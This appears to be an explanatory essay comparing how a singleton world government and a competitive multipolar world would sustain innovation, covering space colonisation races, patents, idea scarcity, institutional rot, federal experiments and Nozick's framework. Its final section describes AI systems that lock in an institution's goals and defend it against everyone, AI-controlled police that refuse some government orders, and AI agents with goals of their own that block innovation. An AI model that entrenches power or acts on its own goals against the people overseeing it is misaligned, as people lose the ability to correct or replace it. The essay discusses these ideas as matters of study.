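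Art and play might survive as a way of showing off, since only a fit or wealthy being has the resources for an extravagant display. Bostrom doubts this because an auditor could check the same qualities more efficiently, just as lenders already trust a bank statement more than a Rolex as evidence of wealth.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applies selection to the settlement of space. Colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch small ships, or "seeds", towards other stars. Whoever lands first keeps the star. If a colony waits $s$ years and then launches seeds at speed $v$ towards stars at distance $x$, each generation takes about $s+x/v$ years. The colonists at the very front are those whose strategy achieves

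$$\max\ \frac{x}{s+x/v}\quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{N}{A}\ge 1,$$

where $N$ is the number of seeds a colony launches and $A$ is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip on average. They go as fast as they can without dying out.

Suppose the stars are 10 light years apart and seeds travel at half the speed of light, so a trip takes 20 years. A lineage whose colonies launch new seeds after 30 years advances 10 light years every 50 years. A lineage that spends 80 years at each star, building universities, advances the same distance every 100 years. After 10,000 years, the first lineage is 2,000 light years from home and the second is 1,000, and the first has had first choice of the stars along the way. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

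The model can't show that competition stops invention, because Hanson assumes that technology has already stopped changing. Without that assumption, colonies that kept inventing could overtake the others. If one colony delayed its launch by 60 years to develop seeds that travel at 80% of the speed of light, each trip would take 12.5 years instead of 20. Its descendants would catch up after eight trips and then pull ahead. But selection would favor only inventions that helped colonists expand, and even the best seed could not make the trip in less than ten years.

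Hanson's result also depends on many generations of short trips. *Space races* points out that colonists who travelled much further at a time would go through few generations, so selection would have less effect. Hanson later wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

Trade could protect slower, more inventive civilisations. Goldstein and Salib imagine one civilisation specialising in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, with both gaining from trade. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who co-wrote a standard textbook on quantum computing, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026 that different civilisations might develop very different technologies, which would give them more to exchange. But people don't trade with chimpanzees, and Nielsen added that groups often start to dominate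 their neighbours when they become much stronger than them.

An inventive community might also survive without growing as fast as its competitors. Bostrom notes that less efficient beings could keep their numbers while becoming an ever smaller share of the population, if others respected their property. He doubts that others would, and thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if they did, because those who expanded would waste everything else. Still, one small community may be enough for novelty to continue.

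### Secrets and wars

Rivals have good reason to hide what they discover. Suppose ten powers each make ten discoveries, and any two discoveries might combine into something new. There are 4,950 pairs to try if all the powers publish, but only 450 if they all keep their discoveries secret, because each power can then try only the 45 pairs among its own. A period of separation can help, as it did in Derex and Boyd's virus game, but the students had to share their results before they could combine the two lines.

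Patents are the usual remedy for firms, because they give an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing the invention. Goldstein and Salib also mention prizes and subsidies. A patent is worth much less against a foreign power that ignores it, so rival powers would need an agreement they could enforce.

They might also destroy one another. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in Nautilus that settling space could make human extinction more likely, drawing partly on theories about how states behave when no government stands above them. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture largely flawed.

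War usually leaves both sides worse off than a bargain would. Suppose two powers dispute territory worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 20 from fighting. The first can expect a net 40 from a war and the second 20. Any division that gives the first between 40 and 80 is better for both. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, gives two reasons why rational powers may still fight. They may have different information about who would win, or the weaker one may fear that the stronger will use its gains from a bargain to demand more.

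Some of Assadi's remedies are simple, such as having each side deposit a large sum that it would lose by breaking the agreement. Inspection is harder. In a 2015 contest, entrants wrote nuclear-inspection code that looked correct but was rigged to give false results. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a state could get credit for dismantling fakes.

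Rivals can sometimes enforce rules without an outside authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered places. Each fisher drew a starting place by lot and moved to the next place each day. Colonists could share out unclaimed stars by a similar rule, but monitoring neighbours several light years away would be harder.

Patents, treaties and inspections are forms of coordination. Assadi concedes that the boundary between strong agreements and a world government may be fuzzy. A competitive world that protected its inventiveness in these ways would therefore have much in common with a loosely governed singleton.

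### Running out of ideas

None of these protections would help if there were nothing left to invent. The usual starting point for this worry is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They treat the growth of productivity as

$$\text{growth}=\text{research productivity}\times\text{number of researchers}.$$

If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity in the industry therefore fell by about 7% a year. According to Asterisk, yields of major American crops grew at a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them increased 6- to 24-fold.

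This is strong evidence that steady percentage growth takes more and more research. It is less clear evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, and the OECD describes a dispute over the choice of measure. Suppose a fixed team of researchers raises a crop's yield by 10 units every year. That is 10% growth when the yield is 100, but only 1% when it is 1,000. Bloom and colleagues' measure would show a 90% fall in research productivity, although the team still adds 10 units a year.

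*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) looks at inventions more directly, following American firms' patents over 45 years. It found that the average number of patents for a given amount of research had risen. Firms whose patenting grew faster still had faster growth in output per worker, but the growth that patents didn't account for had declined. Asterisk, using an earlier version of the study, reports that firms now produce three times as many "breakthrough" patents per research dollar as in 1977. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

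Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may have become more eager to file them. But if Fort and colleagues are right, part of the slowdown comes from what happens after an invention. Asterisk attributes this to markets in which less productive firms have gained ground on more productive ones. In that case, more productive firms would be failing to replace less productive ones, which could happen in a competitive economy even while good ideas were still plentiful.

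Nielsen, whom Goldstein and Salib cite, doubts that ideas are close to running out, because a field's basic laws can lead to new inventions. Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others worked out the basic theory of computation in the 1930s. That theory made public-key cryptography possible, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, but nobody saw this for decades. Physicists also keep finding new phases of matter beyond solids, liquids and gases.

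Nielsen compares research to a dessert buffet. The best desserts go first, so the choice gets worse unless somebody restocks the table. In his analogy, new fields such as computer science restock it. He thinks Bloom and colleagues' examples are too narrow to capture this, though he accepts that there seem to be some diminishing returns. He also calls his view of how many deep principles remain "speculation and instinct". The history of computing supports him, but it covers only about ninety years, a very short time compared with the future he has in mind.

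If useful ideas run out, a singleton will run out of them too, because changing who searches doesn't add to the supply. Suppose a million useful ideas remain, and each year a competitive world finds 2% of those left while a singleton finds 1%. After a century, the competitive world has about 133,000 left to find and the singleton about 366,000. After 2,000 years, neither is likely to have any left. Both would also run out if the singleton were faster.

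The two worlds might differ more afterwards. Assadi suggests that rapid technological change now prevents any one set of practices from taking over, because conditions change before the most competitive practices spread everywhere. If technology stopped changing, those practices would have time to spread and might then last indefinitely. Hanson's frontier, with its fixed technology, shows one possible result. Even a temporary slowdown could be dangerous for a competitive world, because selection might eliminate the unusual communities most likely to find something new.

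## Could a singleton keep innovating?

A singleton could protect slow, unusual communities that competition might eliminate. Through its control of taxes and territory, it could subsidize them or reserve some stars for settlers who would lose a race to reach them. Bostrom calls this reshaping the population's "fitness function", the rule that determines who multiplies, and counts it among the advantages of a singleton. But the protection would last only as long as the singleton continued to value unusual communities.

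### No outside help

A singleton could leave room for independent agents, and it could also create variety deliberately. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine might use evolutionary algorithms to increase the diversity of the society it governed. A single program can maintain a varied population, at least on a small scale, as novelty search and MAP-Elites do.

Bostrom adds that the machine would do this only if diversity helped it achieve its goals. A machine built to advance science would probably encourage variety, but one built to keep everybody safe and comfortable might find a few arrangements that worked and stop experimenting to avoid unnecessary risk.

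He also warns that a singleton would lose several protections that stagnant states have today:

| What can rescue a stagnant state | What a singleton might use instead |
|---|---|
| Other states overtake it or intervene | Voters or courts remove its leaders |
| Its people emigrate | People move to a self-governing region |
| Foreign technology filters in | Regions and firms copy one another |
| Flourishing foreign societies inspire reform | Flourishing regions inspire reform |

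The right-hand column builds on Bostrom's suggestion that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an "internal ecology of different societies". A bad singleton could abolish all of these substitutes, while a bad state usually can't get rid of its neighbours.

Over very long periods, the chance of recovery matters more than the risk of stagnation. Suppose a state has a 1% chance of stagnating in each generation and, once stagnant, a 10% chance of recovering in each generation, thanks to its neighbours. In the long run, it will be inventive about 91% of the time. Suppose instead that a singleton has only a 0.1% chance of stagnating in each generation but can never recover. Its chance of still being inventive is 90% after 100 generations, 37% after 1,000 and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

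### Why large systems might rot

Hanson calls the tendency of large systems to decay *rot*. His best example is software, which he discusses with the philosopher Agnes Callard in *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Engineers try to make a program *modular*, meaning that its parts depend on one another as little as possible. Cars are modular because a carmaker can redesign the windscreen without touching the brakes.

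Software can become harder and harder to modify over decades even if its files never lose a bit. Customers ask for new features and computers change, and each adaptation usually requires matching changes in several parts of the program. Anyone who later alters one of those parts has to alter the others to match.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can get out of hand. Suppose each change to one part forces changes to $r$ other parts on average, each of which forces further changes at the same rate. If $r$ is below 1, the total number of changes is

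$$1+r+r^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

One improvement requires 1.25 changes when $r=0.2$, five when $r=0.8$, and 20 when $r=0.95$. Once $r$ reaches 1, a single improvement can require changes throughout the whole system. A program or a government could therefore seem manageable for a long time and then become almost impossible to reform.

Hanson sees the same process in law. He says most people could go to court without a lawyer 150 years ago, but the law has since acquired so many rules and tests that even jurors need a judge to guide them. Firms invent procedures as they grow, until how one department works depends on the habits of all the others. In a related example from biology, species that adapt closely to one stable environment tend to leave fewer descendant species than generalists do.

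Owners can slow the rot by *refactoring*, which means simplifying a system's overall structure while keeping most of its contents. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives the legal example of the Roman emperor Justinian, who had the empire's laws restructured and simplified. When Callard asks why people can't just keep refactoring, Hanson replies that it works less well when repeated.

A world government might also respond to rot by forbidding change. Hanson says that departments in an old company protect their arrangements by objecting to one another's proposals. If 20 departments each have a veto, and each independently approves 90% of proposals, only about 12% pass. Such a company eventually loses customers to younger firms, but a world government would have no younger rivals.

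Callard doesn't deny that a world government might end innovation, but she doubts that this would be so bad. A world that stopped changing could still have peace and literature, and people still read about Socrates long after Athens declined.

### Do states decay with age?

The best evidence on Hanson's analogy with empires comes from Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*. They studied how long premodern states lasted, using methods from medical research on human lifespans. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, their data covered 324 states. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off, whereas a person's risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years.

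The rise in risk supports Hanson, and a second database showed a similar pattern. But an earlier study of 42 empires found no effect of age, as the researchers acknowledge (quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024). The levelling off is also hard to interpret, because it might mean either that decay stops or that the fragile states have already fallen and only sturdier ones remain.

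Even if the risk of a state ending stays constant from year to year, the state is unlikely to survive over long periods. If an old state had a 0.5% chance of ending each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting another 200 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting another 1,000.

These figures measure how long states last, not how inventive they are. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp marks the beginning and end of a state by major changes in its "form, function, and/or sovereignty". A state can count as having ended when a new elite takes power, even if its engineers and scholars carry on as before. Tim Lenton, who worked on the study, says some long-lived societies survived crises by reinventing themselves.

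A singleton could also decay without ending. Many of the states in the data fell to conquerors, and a singleton would face none. Hanson gives the example of armies that perform badly in their first war after a long peace, because nobody had tested them. Regulators can likewise last for decades while getting worse at their work. He acknowledges on Overcoming Bias that old firms don't seem to die faster than young ones, although they grow more slowly.

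Hanson compares systems that grow with systems that rot, but he doesn't consider that a growing system could exist inside a rotting one. Industries with many firms, which he counts among the systems that grow, usually operate under a single government that enforces their contracts. That government may rot while the industries keep innovating, if they don't depend on it for too much.

Simple rules also seem to last better than complicated ones. Hanson mentions programs for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which still work decades later because mathematicians don't change the definitions. A rule that no region may invade another might last in the same way, while rules about which medicines are safe would need constant revision. If Hanson is right about the cause of rot, a singleton that enforced peace and little else would be in much less danger of rot than one that managed medicine,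 schools and research.

Good management alone would not keep a singleton innovating. Hanson invented *futarchy*, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that a futarchy whose goals were to preserve itself and please its residents would be very good at preventing rivals, while its residents lived comfortably and its culture drifted towards extinction.

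### Markets and elections

Goldstein and Salib are more confident that a large civilisation can keep correcting itself. They compare today's worries about the far future to those of Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in early industry but didn't foresee how institutions would respond. Wages rose, and democracies built welfare states. Nobody could have predicted those responses in detail, and Goldstein and Salib expect markets and elections to keep producing unforeseen solutions.

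One of their arguments explains why elected leaders might pay for research. A leader needs the support of a group large enough to keep them in office, and can win it with private benefits or with *public goods*, which everyone can use. Suppose a leader can either hand out $1 billion or spend it on research worth $10 to each person. A dictator who depends on 1,000 officers can give each of them $1 million, so the officers will prefer the money. An elected leader who depends on 500 million voters can give each of them only $2, so research is the better way to win their votes. The incentive is strongest for research that benefits voters before the next election.

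Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because it corrects errors. Voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. But stagnation may be hard to notice without another society for comparison. For example, people who have always had the same medicines cannot easily tell that better ones should have appeared by now.

If artificial minds could vote, anyone who could afford enough computing power could create millions of loyal voters. Goldstein and Salib suggest remedies, including a cap on AIs' total share of the vote and a requirement that new AIs vary at random in their ideology. Random variation would also make AIs' search for new ideas somewhat more independent, since copies of one AI system tend to think alike.

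The federation they imagine might itself be a singleton. Its broadest levels impose the fewest requirements. If the broadest level only arranged negotiations between planets, the world would be multipolar. But if it could defeat any planet that started a war, control taxation, and settle territorial claims, it would meet Bostrom's definition. Elections and the separation of powers prevent any one person or branch from controlling everything, but the branches together can still rule without a rival.

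### Three ingredients from within

Independent search is probably the easiest ingredient for a singleton to supply. It could give a hundred research foundations permanent endowments, let each choose its own directors, and forbid officials to take the money back. It could also let regions run their own schools, which would avoid the uniformity that examinations may have brought to imperial China. This would be fairly cheap, because even if the foundations controlled a tenth of the research budget and wasted all of it, the singleton would still have the rest.

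Rivalry is also easy to create, but harder to create well. Hanson recommends the example of sport, where organisers set a tournament's rules, let anybody enter a team and don't tell the teams how to train. A singleton could run research prizes and markets in the same way. Callard replies that competition in academic philosophy has mostly made applicants and papers look alike. This may be because they have to please similar judges, so a singleton would need many kinds of judge, including customers. It would also have to let unsuccessful competitors fail, which Soviet banks generally did not do.

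Institutions are harder to replace the higher they sit in a hierarchy. Customers can abandon a firm, and a government can close a laboratory, but Hanson observes in Minds Almost Meeting that governments very rarely abolish a regulatory agency. A singleton could give every agency a fixed term of, say, 20 years, after which it would close unless somebody made a case for keeping it.

Replacing the top authority is the hardest change for a singleton to make. Elections can change its leaders, and amendments can change some of its rules. But if one region developed a better form of government and other regions wanted to adopt it, the existing authority would have to let the new system take over. In a multipolar world, that region could grow stronger than its neighbours without their consent.

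### When rulers block innovation

Rulers may have good reason to refuse an innovation that would make the economy richer, because it could also weaken their hold on power. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) calls this the *political replacement effect*. It resembles Arrow's replacement effect, except that Arrow's monopolist risks losing only the profits from an older product.

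For example, suppose a ruler who keeps power earns 100 without a new technology and 130 with it. A ruler who loses power earns nothing. Three rulers in different positions might face these choices:

| Position of the ruler | Chance of keeping power if the ruler blocks it | Chance if the ruler allows it | Expected income from blocking | Expected income from allowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces strong political competition | 20% | 50% | 20 | 65 |
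| Faces little competition but is insecure | 90% | 60% | 90 | 78 |
| Is highly entrenched | 99% | 98% | 99 | 127 |

Only an insecure ruler blocks the technology. A ruler with strong competitors risks losing power by holding the country back, and an entrenched ruler has little to fear. Acemoglu and Robinson find the same pattern in their model, where blocking is most likely when the ruler faces some competition but not a lot.

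They use it to explain why the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industry in the nineteenth century while Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised. The Austrian emperor Francis I, for instance, opposed a railway because he feared it would bring revolution.

A foreign threat can lead the insecure ruler to allow the technology. If blocking it gave an enemy a 25% chance of conquering the country, the ruler's expected income from blocking would fall from 90 to 67.5, and allowing it would become the better choice. Russia, for example, began serious reforms after losing the Crimean War in 1856. A singleton would not face this pressure because it would have no foreign rivals.

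The model is fairly reassuring about a completely secure singleton, because such a ruler resembles the model's entrenched ruler. But a new singleton might be insecure for decades. Its security might also depend on particular technologies. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and reliable lie detection could help a singleton form, while cryptography could make some kinds harder to establish. A singleton of those kinds would have a reason to suppress cryptography for as long as it ruled, even if it welcomed new medicines and spacecraft.

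The entrenched ruler in the example also allows the technology only because it brings in more income. A ruler who already had everything it wanted would gain nothing from innovation and might block it over even a 1% risk.

### Nozick's framework

A singleton could have less power over innovation if most decisions were left to communities that people can join and leave. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed this kind of arrangement in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He begins with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, but everyone in it can leave and create another. If you exploited everybody in your world, they would leave. The worlds that last are those whose members can't imagine a better one that would accept them.

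For the real world, Nozick wanted a common framework under which people could found any sort of community they liked, as long as they didn't force anyone to join. A community could be a commune, a monastery or a town with no taxes, and its rules could be as strict as its members accepted. He thought nobody knew enough to design the best society, so it was better to let people try many and abandon the ones that failed.

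Someone would still have to stop communities from attacking one another and protect each person's right to leave. If one authority did this for the whole world, it would be a singleton with very few tasks. Communities would search independently and compete for members, and worse ones would lose out to better ones, so the framework could supply all three ingredients below the level of the singleton.

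A singleton might even innovate better than a world of separate states. Suppose one person in a million wants to join a certain experiment. A closed country of five million would have about five such people, too few to found a town. A world of eight billion with free movement would have about 8,000.

But people choose communities for many reasons besides inventiveness. If a comfortable, unchanging town attracts everyone from a demanding, inventive one, Nozick's framework gives people what they want but reduces innovation. It also works badly for people who can't afford to move, and for children whose parents never tell them about other ways of life. Nozick recognised that leaving would be harder in reality than in his thought experiment. And because nobody can move outside the framework, communities can't test alternatives to the rules they all share.

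### Federal experiments

Federations already let regions try different policies. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis observed that a single state could act as a laboratory for social and economic experiments without putting the rest of the country at risk. This is a popular argument for federalism, but the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in 1980 that politicians who want to be re-elected may avoid risky experiments and wait to copy other states' successes.

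Suppose a policy has an even chance of working. If it works, it is worth 10 to every region that adopts it, so on average it is worth 5 to each. Testing it costs the region that tries it 3. A region on its own would run the test and expect to gain 2. But with $n$ regions, each would prefer another to pay. If every region tests the policy with the same probability $q$, they are all content with that probability when testing and waiting bring the same reward:

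$$5-3=5\left[1-(1-q)^{n-1}\right].$$

With two regions, the chance $q$ that each runs the test is 40%, so there is a 36% chance that neither does. With ten regions, $q$ falls to about 5.5%, and the chance that nobody runs the test rises to 57%. Adding regions makes the test less likely to happen, even though its results would help more people. A central authority could pay one region to run it.

In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2015) show that regions may also choose the wrong experiments. Regions in their model want somewhat different policies but can learn from one another. It would be best for them to test policies that suit several regions, but each picks one that its neighbours won't want to copy, so that the neighbours have to run their own experiments. Steven Callander described a state's reasoning to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015): "So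 I choose a policy that fits me perfectly".

One remedy in the same model is to let regions experiment first, then have the central government choose one policy and impose it on all of them. The regions then compete to have their own policies chosen, which gives them more reason to experiment and to choose policies that others could accept.

The tournament may be good for finding one policy but bad for open-ended innovation. Once the centre has imposed the winner, nobody develops the alternatives further, much as Derex and Boyd's fully connected students abandoned one line of remedies. A singleton could restrict the tournament to cases where regions need a common rule, or end each common rule after a few decades and let the regions' policies diverge again. Some of the variety that Callander and Harstad treat as waste might also become useful when conditions change.

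Economists disagree about whether central governments experiment less. In *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, Cai and Treisman (2007) use a model of voting to compare centralised and decentralised democracies. They find that centralisation usually leads to more policy experiments than would be best for society, and decentralisation to fewer. But a central government that imposes one new policy after another on everybody explores only one path at a time, and a bad experiment harms the whole country.

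Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, point out that experiments also differ in how rigorous they are and in which level of government designs them. A singleton could learn more about what caused a success by assigning policies to regions at random and comparing the results, which independent states would rarely agree to. But the regions would then be testing the singleton's ideas, so it would also need to let some regions try their own.

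### Can the authority bind itself?

All these arrangements require the authority to promise that it will leave the foundations and regions alone, even if one of them develops something that threatens its power. That promise would be easy to keep while the experiments were harmless.

Reputation often makes promises credible. A government may leave a company's factory alone because seizing it would frighten other investors. But this works only if the government expects to remain in power long enough to suffer the consequences. If an experiment would end the authority's rule, the authority has no future reputation to protect by allowing it, and will be tempted to break its promise in the case that matters most.

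Sharing power is a stronger safeguard. Goldstein and Salib describe a model in which the rich promise to help the poor in order to prevent a revolution. The poor don't believe them, because the rich could stop helping once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is hard to take back. A singleton could similarly give its regions vetoes and a share in choosing judges.

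This protection has a limit, because a region with enough weapons to defend its experiment against the centre would make the world multipolar. A singleton can let a region's ideas take over by agreement, but it would stop being a singleton if it gave the region the power to impose them.

Human institutions drift as their members die and new ones reinterpret the rules. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals in great detail and pursue them for millions of years. An AI-run institution could store many copies of its original instructions, along with AI systems that understood them, and use these to check that later systems still followed the same goals. It would also need enough power to defend itself against everyone else.

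A singleton could enforce a rule that protected experiments. Suppose AI systems controlled the world's police and weapons, and refused any order to close a laboratory that had broken no law. The government couldn't suppress an idea it found threatening. People could replace the whole government, and the AI systems would protect the new one in the same way.

But the same technology could protect a government from its critics just as reliably. It could also preserve a mistake in a well-meant rule. If the founders let the authority stop "dangerous" experiments, later rulers could apply the word to anything they disliked. But a rule with no exceptions would require the system to protect even a laboratory about to release a deadly virus.

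Letting people amend the rule would help them correct such mistakes, but a majority could then abolish the protection. As a compromise, the authority could suspend an experiment immediately for a year, but close it permanently only after two votes held ten years apart. The delay would give people time to change their minds or elect somebody else. It would be less helpful to a small group of researchers who ran out of money in the meantime.

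Goldstein and Salib think such lasting control is unlikely to arise in liberal societies. They argue that no institution has ever been as dominant as Finnveden and colleagues assume, and they see no clear reason why people with different values would agree to create one. This is a reason to doubt that a singleton will form this way, but it offers little protection if one does. They also note that the AI agents a state relies on may have goals of their own. In that case, the agents enforcing the rules could have the same reasons to block innovation as the rulers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.
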